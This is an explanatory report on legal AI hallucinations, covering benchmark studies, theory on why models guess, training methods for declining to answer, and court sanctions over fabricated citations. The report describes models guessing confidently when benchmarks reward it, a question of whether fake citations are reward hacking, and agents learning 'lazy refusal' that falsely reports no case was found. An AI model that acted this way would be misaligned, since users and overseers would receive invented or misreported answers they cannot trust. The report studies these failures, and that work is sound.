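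LexisNexis's claim was true in the narrowest sense, because its links led to real documents. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered a real but obscure case by a different judge. Thomson Reuters had defined hallucinations in a 2023 press release as plausible responses that are "completely false", so a half-right answer would not count. Lawyers reading the advertisements could hardly have guessed either definition.

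Another objection is that the questions were too hard. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions deliberately, because those are the ones lawyers need research tools for, and they do not present 17% or 33% as the error rate in everyday use. The figures are also dated. Lexis+ AI's answers were already changing during the test, and Berman (2026) warns in *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* that the study seems to describe older versions of the products. Thomson Reuters launched a successor, CoCounsel Legal, in August 2025.

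### AI products against lawyers, 2025

Eighteen months after the Stanford-led test, a comparison with human lawyers produced much more favourable results. For *VLAIR* (2025), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, six large law firms helped supply 200 questions of the kind their lawyers research, with reference answers. In July 2025, Vals AI put the questions to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. Practising lawyers answered the same questions over two weeks and could use any tools except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

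Half of the score was for accuracy, 40% for the sources cited and 10% for presentation. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT and the legal products averaged 80%, compared with 71% for the lawyers, according to LawNext, a legal technology site. The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT for the sources they cited.

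These scores can't be read as an improvement on the 65% and 42% of 2024, because the two tests score answers differently. If an answer states the law correctly and cites three real cases, but one of them does not support it, Magesh and colleagues would call the answer hallucinated. A Vals grader could give it full marks for accuracy and presentation and half marks for sources, for a total of 80%. An accurate but partial answer counts as correct in the 2024 test but loses marks at Vals. This deduction probably lowered the scores of the lawyers, who wrote shorter answers and had fewer scores of zero than the AI products.

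The questions were also easier to search for because Vals told each product which body of law to look in, such as federal case law. This made the products less likely to return a rule from the wrong place. Scores fell by an average of 14 points on questions involving more than one jurisdiction, though there were only 14 such questions and ChatGPT's score did not fall.

ChatGPT searches the web by default, and Vals left that on, so ChatGPT was also using retrieval when it nearly tied with the legal products. The near-tie therefore does not show that models no longer need a legal database. ChatGPT did better than the legal products at citing sources when a question needed the latest information, perhaps because those products often search only their own collections.

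The largest publishers are missing from the Vals results. LawNext reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and gave no reason, while a third publisher, vLex, joined but withdrew before publication, saying that the test did not suit enterprise products. Vals lets any vendor withdraw before publication, so the published results come only from companies willing to have them seen. At least one participant is also a Vals customer. Unlike the 2024 test, this one includes a human comparison. Lawyers working without AI also give incomplete and wrong answers, and the AI products scored higher on three-quarters of these questions.

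### Real case, wrong claim

A misgrounded answer can pass a quick check because every visible part of it is genuine. In the 2024 test, for example, Lexis+ AI stated that a new Missouri law makes unauthorised sleeping and camping on state-owned land a misdemeanour, and cited *Byrd v. State*, 679 S.W.3d 492. A careful reader might check that answer in this order.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the case exist at that volume and page? | Yes |
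| Is it about the camping law? | Yes |
| Does the opinion describe the law in these terms? | Yes |
| Does it support the claim that such camping is now an offence? | No: the court struck the law down |

The description came from the opinion's background section, and the holding was the reverse of what the user needed to know. A program that looks up citations would check only the first question. One that compares the answer's wording with the opinion's might reach the third question and approve the answer.

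Taranukhin and Shwartz propose to grade answers on the last question by checking each claim that could change what the user does if it were false. They label whether the source supports the claim directly, supports it through a legal inference, supports only a narrower version, does not address it or contradicts it. They tried the labels on 18 short answers they had written themselves and often found partial support, where the cited rule was true in general but did not settle the user's case. They argue that refusing to answer does not solve the problem, since it withholds what the source does support. For the Missouri question, a better answer would say that the legislature banned the camping and that the state's Supreme Court struck the ban down in 2023. The exercise shows that people can apply the labels, but no one has yet used this method to measure how often current products would fail.

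A second model might be able to do the checking. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of recent decisions by New York's highest court, each with a one-line claim about the decision. Lawyers often put such a claim in brackets after a citation, as in "(holding that the search was unlawful)". The models had to identify which claims the decision supported (a quarter of the 3,396), which contradicted it (half), and which added something it did not contain (a quarter).

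Of the seven models tested on checking claims against court opinions, Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, at 97%, and Llama 3.3 the least, at 81%. Gemini 3 Flash had also been used to help build the test, so its score may be inflated. Overall, the models marked as supported 4.3% of the claims that the opinion contradicted and 15.4% of those with no basis in it. Confirming that a claim has no basis requires checking the whole opinion, while one conflicting sentence is enough to show a contradiction. The models had the most trouble with claims that the court had discussed a relevant precedent when the opinion never mentioned it. Among the contradicted claims, the hardest were those that attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge, or the reverse.

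One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". That phrase does not appear in the decision, which cites only the section number of the traffic law. Most models marked the claim as supported, presumably because they again relied on memory of what the section covers. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the task was to rely on the text alone. Taranukhin and Shwartz might well accept the claim as supported through a legal inference, and so might a judge. Some of the measured error therefore depends on how strict the standard for support is, but a claim that cites a precedent the decision does not discuss would fail under either standard.

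Only eight claims misled all seven models, so comparing answers from several models would catch many of the mistakes. The task was easier than real research because each model was given the right opinion.

### CoCounsel in court and in its maker's own test

In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), misgrounded claims got past a lawyer with decades of experience. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug charges, and the trial judge found that he had directed others, which raised his recommended sentence. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, appealed. Howe had a staff member upload the trial documents to CoCounsel, the AI platform in Westlaw, and then spent six hours working on the draft it produced.

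The file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", was the judges' first clue. All the authorities in question were real, but three quotations attributed to them were false. The brief also stated that the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. The defendant did win in a second case, *United States v. Anthony*, but on the question of how to count the people involved in the crime, and that defendant had admitted to being a supervisor. Howe conceded that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly.

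The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait while a new lawyer started the briefs again. The judges rejected the idea that citing real cases excused the conduct, and they cited Magesh and colleagues when warning that tools from trusted providers can also contribute to errors. One brief does not show how often CoCounsel makes such mistakes. The opinion also does not establish whether CoCounsel retrieved the two decisions and misinterpreted them or described them without retrieving them.

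Thomson Reuters has since published its own evaluation, *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026). It reports that experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel Legal's work on 50 complex assignments, such as reading an antitrust complaint and writing a client memo on possible defences. CoCounsel Legal took less than eight minutes per assignment, while the company estimates that a lawyer would need about six hours. The attorneys judged its work stronger than the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40% of the assignments.

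Alexander is the Thomson Reuters vice president responsible for CoCounsel's reliability, and the company designed the test, so the result needs outside confirmation. In the article, Alexander does accept the main point of the 2024 study, writing that a fabricated case is fairly easy to recognise once someone tries to verify it, and that a real case cited for something it does not support can be more dangerous. The company's test now separates these two kinds of error and grades how far a source falls short of the claim. But Alexander doesn't report how often CoCounsel Legal made either error in the 50 assignments, and a memo that is better overall than the expert's can still contain a quotation like those in Howe's brief.

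## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know, 2023–2025

In Patronus AI's test on company filings, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 gave the same number of correct answers when they had to search the shared database, but Llama 2 gave about five times as many wrong ones. A test that counts only correct answers would score them equally, and most of the best-known tests of language models work this way. Adam Kalai of OpenAI, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech and their colleagues think models guess partly because of this scoring and partly because of pretraining, which they argue would lead a model to make false statements even if everything in its training text were true.

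### Facts that appear once in the training text

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied arbitrary facts, which do not follow from any rule. A model that has learned arithmetic can tell that 17 is less than 252,395 without having read it anywhere, but it cannot work out the page on which a court decision begins. Their proof makes five assumptions:

- The training documents are independent random samples from a world that does not change.
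- Each document states at most one arbitrary fact, and no document contains a falsehood.
- Plausible false statements far outnumber true ones.
- Nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement likelier than another. Kalai and Vempala call this regularity.
- The model writes freely, without a question to answer.

The result also depends on calibration, which here means that the model generates statements roughly as often as they occur in real text. If a calibrated model gives each statement in a group a probability of one in a million, their average probability in real text is also one in a million. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because it rewards accurate prediction.

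Suppose 1,000 training documents each cite one court decision, and 200 of them cite a decision that no other document mentions. Because those 200 make up 20% of the sample, the next document from the same source should have about a 20% chance of citing a decision the model has never seen. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.

A calibrated model imitates its training text. If about 20% of the citations in new text of the same kind are absent from its training data, about 20% of the citations it writes will be absent too. Nearly all of these will be false, because the model cannot distinguish the real ones from the false ones, and far more false citations are possible.

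Kalai and Vempala's bound holds with a probability of at least 99% over the random choice of training documents:

h ≥ m − Mis − 300F/H − 7/√n

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| h | Share of the model's statements that are false | to be found |
| m | Facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents | 0.20 |
| Mis | Miscalibration: how far the model's probabilities are from real text | 0 |
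| F/H | True statements for each plausible false one | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| n | Number of training documents | 1,000,000 |

With these values, h is at least 0.20 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19%. If a fifth of the mentions of obscure cases are of cases mentioned only once, a calibrated model that writes case references freely will get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

The rate m is a share of documents, not decisions. If the other 800 documents cite 100 decisions eight times each, 200 of the 300 decisions, or two-thirds, appear only once, but the floor is still about 20%. The errors don't have to concern those 200 decisions, which the model could memorise. The one-off decisions only indicate how many others are missing from the training text.

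The floor cannot be much higher than m. Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated model that makes false statements at a rate of at most m, by reciting facts from its training text most of the time and picking unseen statements at random the rest of the time. The bound also depends on the regularity assumption. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version with weaker assumptions about the probabilities of unseen facts becomes vacuous once the training text is large enough.

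Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between one-off facts and hallucination with very simple models that choose each item based on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, each listing actors, title, director, genre and year, and varied how often records repeated. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. A hallucination rate below the share of one-off facts does not contradict the bound, because miscalibration also rose.

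Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples, which made the models favour what they had already seen. Repeating as few as 5% of the examples cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. These results support the theory in small, controlled models, though the study's reviewers appear to have been Kalai and Vempala themselves.

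### From writing statements to checking them

The first proof did not cover questions or the option of replying "I don't know". OpenAI's 2025 paper, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, added both by treating a language model as a checker of statements.

Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible erroneous ones. The checker faces a test in which half the statements are valid, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors chosen at random. It labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and otherwise labels it an error. If c is the share of the test that the checker labels wrongly, the model's own error rate when it writes is

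err ≥ 2c − V/E − δ

Here δ is another measure of miscalibration: the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining should keep δ small, because if raising or lowering all those probabilities together would improve the model's predictions, training would normally already have done it.

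For example, suppose a decision begins on one of 1,000 pages in a known volume, and the model gives each page a probability of 1/1,000. There are 999 wrong answers, so the threshold is 1/999. Every page falls below it, so δ is 0 and the checker rejects them all, including the right one. The right page makes up half the test, so c is 0.5. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/999, or about 99.9%, which is how often a random page would be wrong.

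The factor of 2 comes from comparing the two tasks. An error that the checker accepts makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as high. When the checker rejects a valid statement, the model has given it too little probability. If the model is calibrated, the missing probability must belong to other statements below the threshold, and most of those are errors.

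Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, apply this to arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. The training text sometimes gives that answer and sometimes "I don't know", which counts as valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

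err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Take a singleton rate of 20%, 999 wrong pages for each case and a perfectly calibrated model. With a billion training examples the floor is about 19%. With a million it is only 8%, because the third term is much larger for small samples.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove this floor. This may be because the model learns how often writers admit ignorance, and the questions those writers could not answer differ from the ones the model cannot answer.

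### How far this explains invented court cases

Kalai and Vempala mention the $5,000 fine in *Mata* in their introduction, but they doubt that their bound explains invented references. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so an article's title usually appears on several websites and in other articles. If nearly every title appears more than once, m is close to zero and the bound allows a model that never invents titles.

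Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model can also make errors because it represents the facts poorly. A neural network has limited room and stores millions of titles less reliably than a database would. Their example of a poor model is an old kind of program that predicts each word from only the two before it. It cannot correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the two sentences are equally common, the program will get the pronoun wrong at least half the time, however often they appear in its training data.

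Both causes probably contribute to errors about court decisions. A routine district court order may appear on one website or only in a subscription database, so the singleton rate for such orders could be high. None of these papers measures it, and the 20% above is only an illustration. Supreme Court opinions appear in many places, so one-off mentions are very unlikely to be the main reason GPT-4 named the wrong author for 80% of the Supreme Court cases in *Large Legal Fictions*.

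The bound also does not cover two failures common in legal and financial answers. The first is outdated information, such as repealed rules and old tax limits, because the bound assumes a world that does not change. The second is misgrounded answers, such as those that misreport a document in the prompt. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to make this error, since the answer can be compared with the document.

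### Exams that give nothing for "I don't know"

These floors apply to a pretrained model before its developer turns it into an assistant. Later training reduces hallucinations and could teach the model to decline when it doesn't know. According to OpenAI, hallucinations persist because developers choose between versions of a model by their test scores, and most tests mark an answer as either right or wrong.

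On a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model with a 30% chance of naming the right case earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Guessing is still the better strategy with a 1% chance, so a model that never admits ignorance will outscore an otherwise identical one that does.

Kalai and his co-authors found that nine of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another model grades replies to real users' requests out of ten. Under its instructions, a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, but one that does not help the user gets 3 or 4. "I don't know" might get the lower score.

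An experiment in the *Nature* version shows how much this marking can hide. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Result | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions, errors cost nothing | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Points per 100 questions, errors cost 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |

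o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, but it gave about three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses a point, GPT-5-mini scores far higher than o4-mini, though a model that declined every question would beat both.

The researchers then told the models that errors would not be penalised and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. It had answered about an additional 62% of the questions, which suggests that it would have got only about one in ten of the declined questions right, compared with 43% of those it had originally answered. GPT-5-mini had therefore been fairly good at declining questions it would have got wrong.

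Training can create the same incentive directly. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so guessing never scores worse than declining to answer.

These results show that guessing is rewarded, but not how many of a model's false statements come from this incentive. In a talk on the OpenAI paper, Vempala described the work as entirely theoretical. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* notes that the OpenAI paper names both lack of knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but does not separate them empirically. A model may invent a case because guessing is strongly rewarded, or because it cannot detect that it lacks the answer. Better marking would help with the first problem but might not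 solve the second.

### Charging for mistakes

OpenAI's paper proposes to state a confidence threshold, t, in each test question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). If p is the model's chance of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than t, the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 by mistake.) A model that is 50% sure has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3, or −1, so it should decline to answer.

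| Chance of being right | Errors cost 0 (t = 0) | Errors cost 1 (t = 50%) | Errors cost 3 (t = 75%) | Errors cost 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

*Expected points for answering. Declining always earns 0.*

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several national school exams have used. The proposal's new elements are telling the model the penalty and using this scoring in the main benchmarks, since developers focus less on separate hallucination tests.

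Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and declined to answer if they did not. In the first comparison, the researchers did not tell the models how errors would count.

| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
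|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

*Error rates calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.*

For every 100 questions, the check removed 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers but also 7 of its right ones. A company that ranked models by accuracy would still reject the check for all four models. When the prompt stated the marking scheme, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, the check selected the better of the two answers and never declined.

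Stating the penalty made the models decline more often, but not often enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, all four models without the check scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. *Honesty over Accuracy* found that stated penalties had even less effect on the leading models it tested, which typically declined under 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even with penalties as large as 100.

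It is also unclear who should set the confidence threshold outside a test. A lawyer looking for leads might welcome a case with a 50% chance of being relevant, because reading it takes a few minutes, but a tenant who will act on a filing deadline without checking it needs much more certainty. Kalai and colleagues accept that users rarely state a threshold, so a model has to infer from the request how serious a mistake would be.

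### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject the view that hallucination is unavoidable, although the title of their paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, has encouraged it. OpenAI's paper gives a counterexample, a program that answers questions from a database, does calculations with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates. The lower bound on hallucination applies only to calibrated models, and the program is miscalibrated because its output is mostly "I don't know", unlike ordinary text.

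Others have argued from the theory of computation that every language model must make errors on an infinite set of possible inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that result in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, but prove that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small. The two results are compatible because the inputs on which a model fails, though infinite in number, may rarely come up in use.

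Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that such guarantees hold only if future questions resemble the training data. In an open world they may not, and any system that goes beyond what it has memorised will sometimes be wrong. Xu agrees that answering "I don't know" avoids many errors, but argues that it doesn't solve the problem. A system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to work out 1 × 2 without having been given the answer. Adding a second model to catch errors doesn't solve the problem either, because it will also encounter cases that were not in its training data.

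Both arguments apply to legal advice, but to different parts of it. A model could in principle decline to give any case citation it has neither memorised nor retrieved, without losing anything useful. But to apply a rule to a tenant's circumstances, it has to go beyond its training text, because no training document describes exactly those circumstances, and it will sometimes be wrong.

Retrieval partly solves this problem by supplying facts that the model never learned. But according to OpenAI's paper, right-or-wrong marking still rewards a model with search for guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

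The academic Wei Xing raises a different, commercial objection in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing argues that the proposed thresholds would damage the experience of using a chatbot, that users want confident answers, and that estimating uncertainty takes more computation, which companies have to pay for. The agreement check runs the model three times for each question, which supports the point about cost. The effect on users is harder to judge from SimpleQA, because people probably ask easier questions most of the time than the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. A well-calibrated assistant would therefore probably decline less often in ordinary use than on the test.

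### Training a model to decline

Since 2025, several groups have changed the reward used in training rather than only how tests are marked. *TruthRL* (2025) explains why the reward matters. Its training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model tries four times to name a case, giving three wrong answers and one "I don't know". If everything except a correct answer scores −1, all four attempts score the same and the model learns nothing from them. If "I don't know" scores 0, the average is −0.75, so training makes declining more likely and the three wrong answers less likely.

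This reward can also teach a model to refuse questions it could have learned to answer. Early in training, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and refusals, so the refusals score highest. Once all four attempts at a question are "I don't know", they all score 0 and the model stops learning from that question. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap" and found that it can prevent accuracy from improving or even reduce it.

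How much accuracy a model loses when it learns to decline depends on how training rewards declining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, varied the reward during training, using the model's several attempts at a question as a sign of whether it knew the answer. Models trained this way declined more appropriately than those trained with a fixed reward on 17 of 31 test sets, only slightly more than half, without lowering accuracy. This shows that a model can sometimes learn when to decline without losing correct answers.

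Models that can search have another reason to refuse, because declining takes much less work than a multi-step search. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "lazy refusal". Its training method first estimates how often the model can answer each training question correctly. It then sets a low reward for declining questions the model usually gets right and a high reward for declining those it usually gets wrong. Training adjusts the reward further if the model refuses too much or too little. With a fixed reward, a legal research agent could learn to report finding no relevant case when one more search would have found one.

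This kind of training works best for questions with a single correct answer, but the answer to a legal question often depends on something the user has not mentioned. The deadline for a federal civil appeal, for example, depends on whether the other side is a federal agency, so a good reply would request that information. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately simplified by sorting replies into correct, wrong and declined. Under their scoring, a request for more information could score no higher than "I don't know".

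## Fabricated authorities in court and attempts to catch them, 2025–2026

When a language model fabricates a case citation and nobody checks it, the judge may be the first person to look it up. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis at HEC Paris and Sciences Po, began collecting court decisions about such citations in April 2025. He had noticed that there was little data on hallucinations in law and wanted to know whether they were a real problem, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

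### What the database counts

Charlotin's database held 116 decisions in May 2025 and 486 by October, when Cronkite News (2025) reported on it. Charlotin listed 1,455 on May 17, 2026, and Robert gives a total of 2,334 on November 23.

A decision qualifies if a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found, or implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Most entries involve invented citations, but false quotations and misdescribed cases also count. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions at his discretion.

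The total leaves out invented cases that nobody caught and those that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to get. Some entries record a warning or an order to explain rather than a punishment. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list in October 2026 and found 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction.

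Nor can anyone turn the count into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI and got right.

The newest figures suggest that the growth has stopped. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely attributes this to better models and tools. But he finds many decisions months after judges issue them, so the latest quarter looks too low. This effect can be large. Subtracting the last three quarters from the total of 2,334 leaves 1,406 decisions from before April 2026. In mid-May the whole database held 1,455, so it can have included few of the decisions from the previous six weeks, although the second quarter eventually reached 435. The fall between the first two quarters is more reliable, but it is only 6%.

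Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park examined millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025 for *A Typology of Typos* and found no spike in invalid citations. About 6% of citations were defective across the whole period, including the years before generative AI. The paper's abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026).

This is compatible with a real rise in invented cases. Suppose a million filings contain ten citations each, and 6% of the citations, or 600,000, contain human errors. If 2,000 of those filings also contain five invented cases each, the number of bad citations rises by 10,000 and the rate goes from 6.0% to 6.1%. Sobel and his co-authors say that telling hallucinations from human error at this scale is remarkably hard. An invented case such as *Varghese* can't be found at all, but they point out that a technically faulty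 citation often still works, because a reader can find the case despite a wrong digit.

### Who files them

Self-represented litigants account for most of the American entries. Vaquill counted 885 among 1,492 entries in October 2026, or 59%. A year earlier, Cronkite News reported 189 out of 324, or 58%. The share barely changed between these two counts because cases involving lawyers grew about as fast, although Liu and colleagues write that it has risen every year. Vaquill found 4 lawyer entries for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for roughly the first nine months of 2026.

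Many people without a lawyer also use AI. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, cites two studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18% of filings made without a lawyer.

The most detailed analysis of the lawyers involved is *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who read 114 American decisions from June 2023 to October 2025 and looked up the lawyers' firms.

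| Size of firm | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5.4% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

Nine in ten were therefore small practices. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Pfefferkorn thinks overwork and too few support staff make small practices vulnerable, which is plausible and fits Schwartz's limited database access in *Mata*. But Pfefferkorn also describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up much of the list even if all lawyers made this mistake equally often. The analysis doesn't compare the 90% with small firms' share of all litigation. Large firms may also have more people who can catch an invented case before it reaches a judge.

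Only 34 of the 114 decisions named the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's tools in 6 and Claude in 5. In Vaquill's later count, only 117 of 587 entries named a tool. Roughly 30 to 40 of those 117 named a product sold to lawyers, so banning only ChatGPT would not have prevented those cases.

In one British case, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court, and two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian's report on the case. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer to an internet search, so the prosecutor may never have opened a chatbot.

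Far fewer cases have been counted in Britain than in the United States. The barrister Matthew Lee had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases by October 28, 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) discusses what that number can show. Journalists at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases affected by AI in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes several of them. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

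Judges can also repeat these errors in their orders. In a Georgia divorce, the husband's lawyer drafted the court's order, a common practice in busy American courts. The draft relied on apparently fake cases, and the trial judge adopted it. The wife appealed, and an appeals court vacated the order, which seems to be the first known ruling won with fabricated AI citations (*It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*). The opposing lawyer and the judge ordinarily act as separate checks on citations, but neither caught the problem before the order took effect.

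### From a faulty brief to a suspension

On November 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer. The case arose from a security company's lawsuit against the city, according to the court system's own account, Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

In April 2025 the city asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, and Wilson filed a brief in reply. About two weeks later the city reported that four of the cases she cited did not exist and that quotations from other cases were false. The judge could not find the four cases either and gave Wilson until September to supply copies or explain why she couldn't.

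Wilson sent 1,395 pages of case law, which did not include the four cases. At a hearing she offered three other decisions with similar names or from different courts and years. She did not admit using AI until the judge asked. The court also found that she had misrepresented seven real cases, and it fined her $7,500.

Wilson agreed to pay in monthly instalments of $250. By her disciplinary hearing in March 2026, she had paid nothing and had not followed the judge's instruction to give the state court a copy of the order against her.

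The invented cases were only part of the reason for the suspension. The disciplinary complaint covered five client matters, and clients in one of them had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. So the decision doesn't show that four fake citations alone would end a lawyer's practice in Ohio.

In *2026 Ohio 965* (2026), an Ohio appeals court considered a filing in which a lawyer quoted inflammatory remarks by a prosecutor and cited the trial transcript for them. The court read the cited passages and concluded that the prosecutor had never made the remarks. In July 2025 the lawyer admitted that a staff member had used AI tools, which made up the quotations, and offered the court his firm's new AI policy. A program that looks up case citations would not have caught the quotations, because they were attributed to the transcript rather than to a case.

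Some lawyers cite more fake cases while explaining earlier ones. In a New York mortgage case, the defendant's lawyer cited six nonexistent cases in an opening brief. When the opposing lawyer noticed, the defendant's lawyer called them citation or formatting errors and cited more fake cases. The same lawyer then acknowledged "a serious error" in a reply brief that cited still more. *Beyond the Mirage*, from the New York State Bar Association, reports 23 fake cases in total.

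### How sanctions have grown

The heaviest penalties now far exceed the $5,000 fine in *Mata*, and they have often followed an attempt to hide or play down the problem.

| Case | Date | Penalty | What made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado | November 2023 | Suspension, 90 days of it served | The lawyer falsely blamed an intern |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon | December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204 | Someone deleted the fake cases but left the claims they had supported |
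| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit | February 2026 | $2,500 | The lawyer was not forthcoming |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit | June 2026 | $2,500 each, and six months' suspension from that court | The lawyers corrected the brief without disclosing their use of AI |
| Wilson, Ohio | November 2026 | Indefinite suspension | Evasion, unpaid fines and other neglected clients |

*From Vaquill and Court News Ohio.*

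In *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the judges wrote that candour would or might have led to a lighter penalty. The Ninth Circuit told lawyers who discover such an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and to explain where it came from.

The typical fine has not grown in the same way. Vaquill found dollar amounts in 158 of the entries for American lawyers, with a median of $3,000, less than the lawyers paid in *Mata*. These amounts include orders to pay the other side's legal fees as well as fines. Some courts impose no penalty. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a federal appeal in which the majority only reminded a creditor's lawyer to take care. Judge Hamilton dissented and would have imposed sanctions like those in the court's other recent cases.

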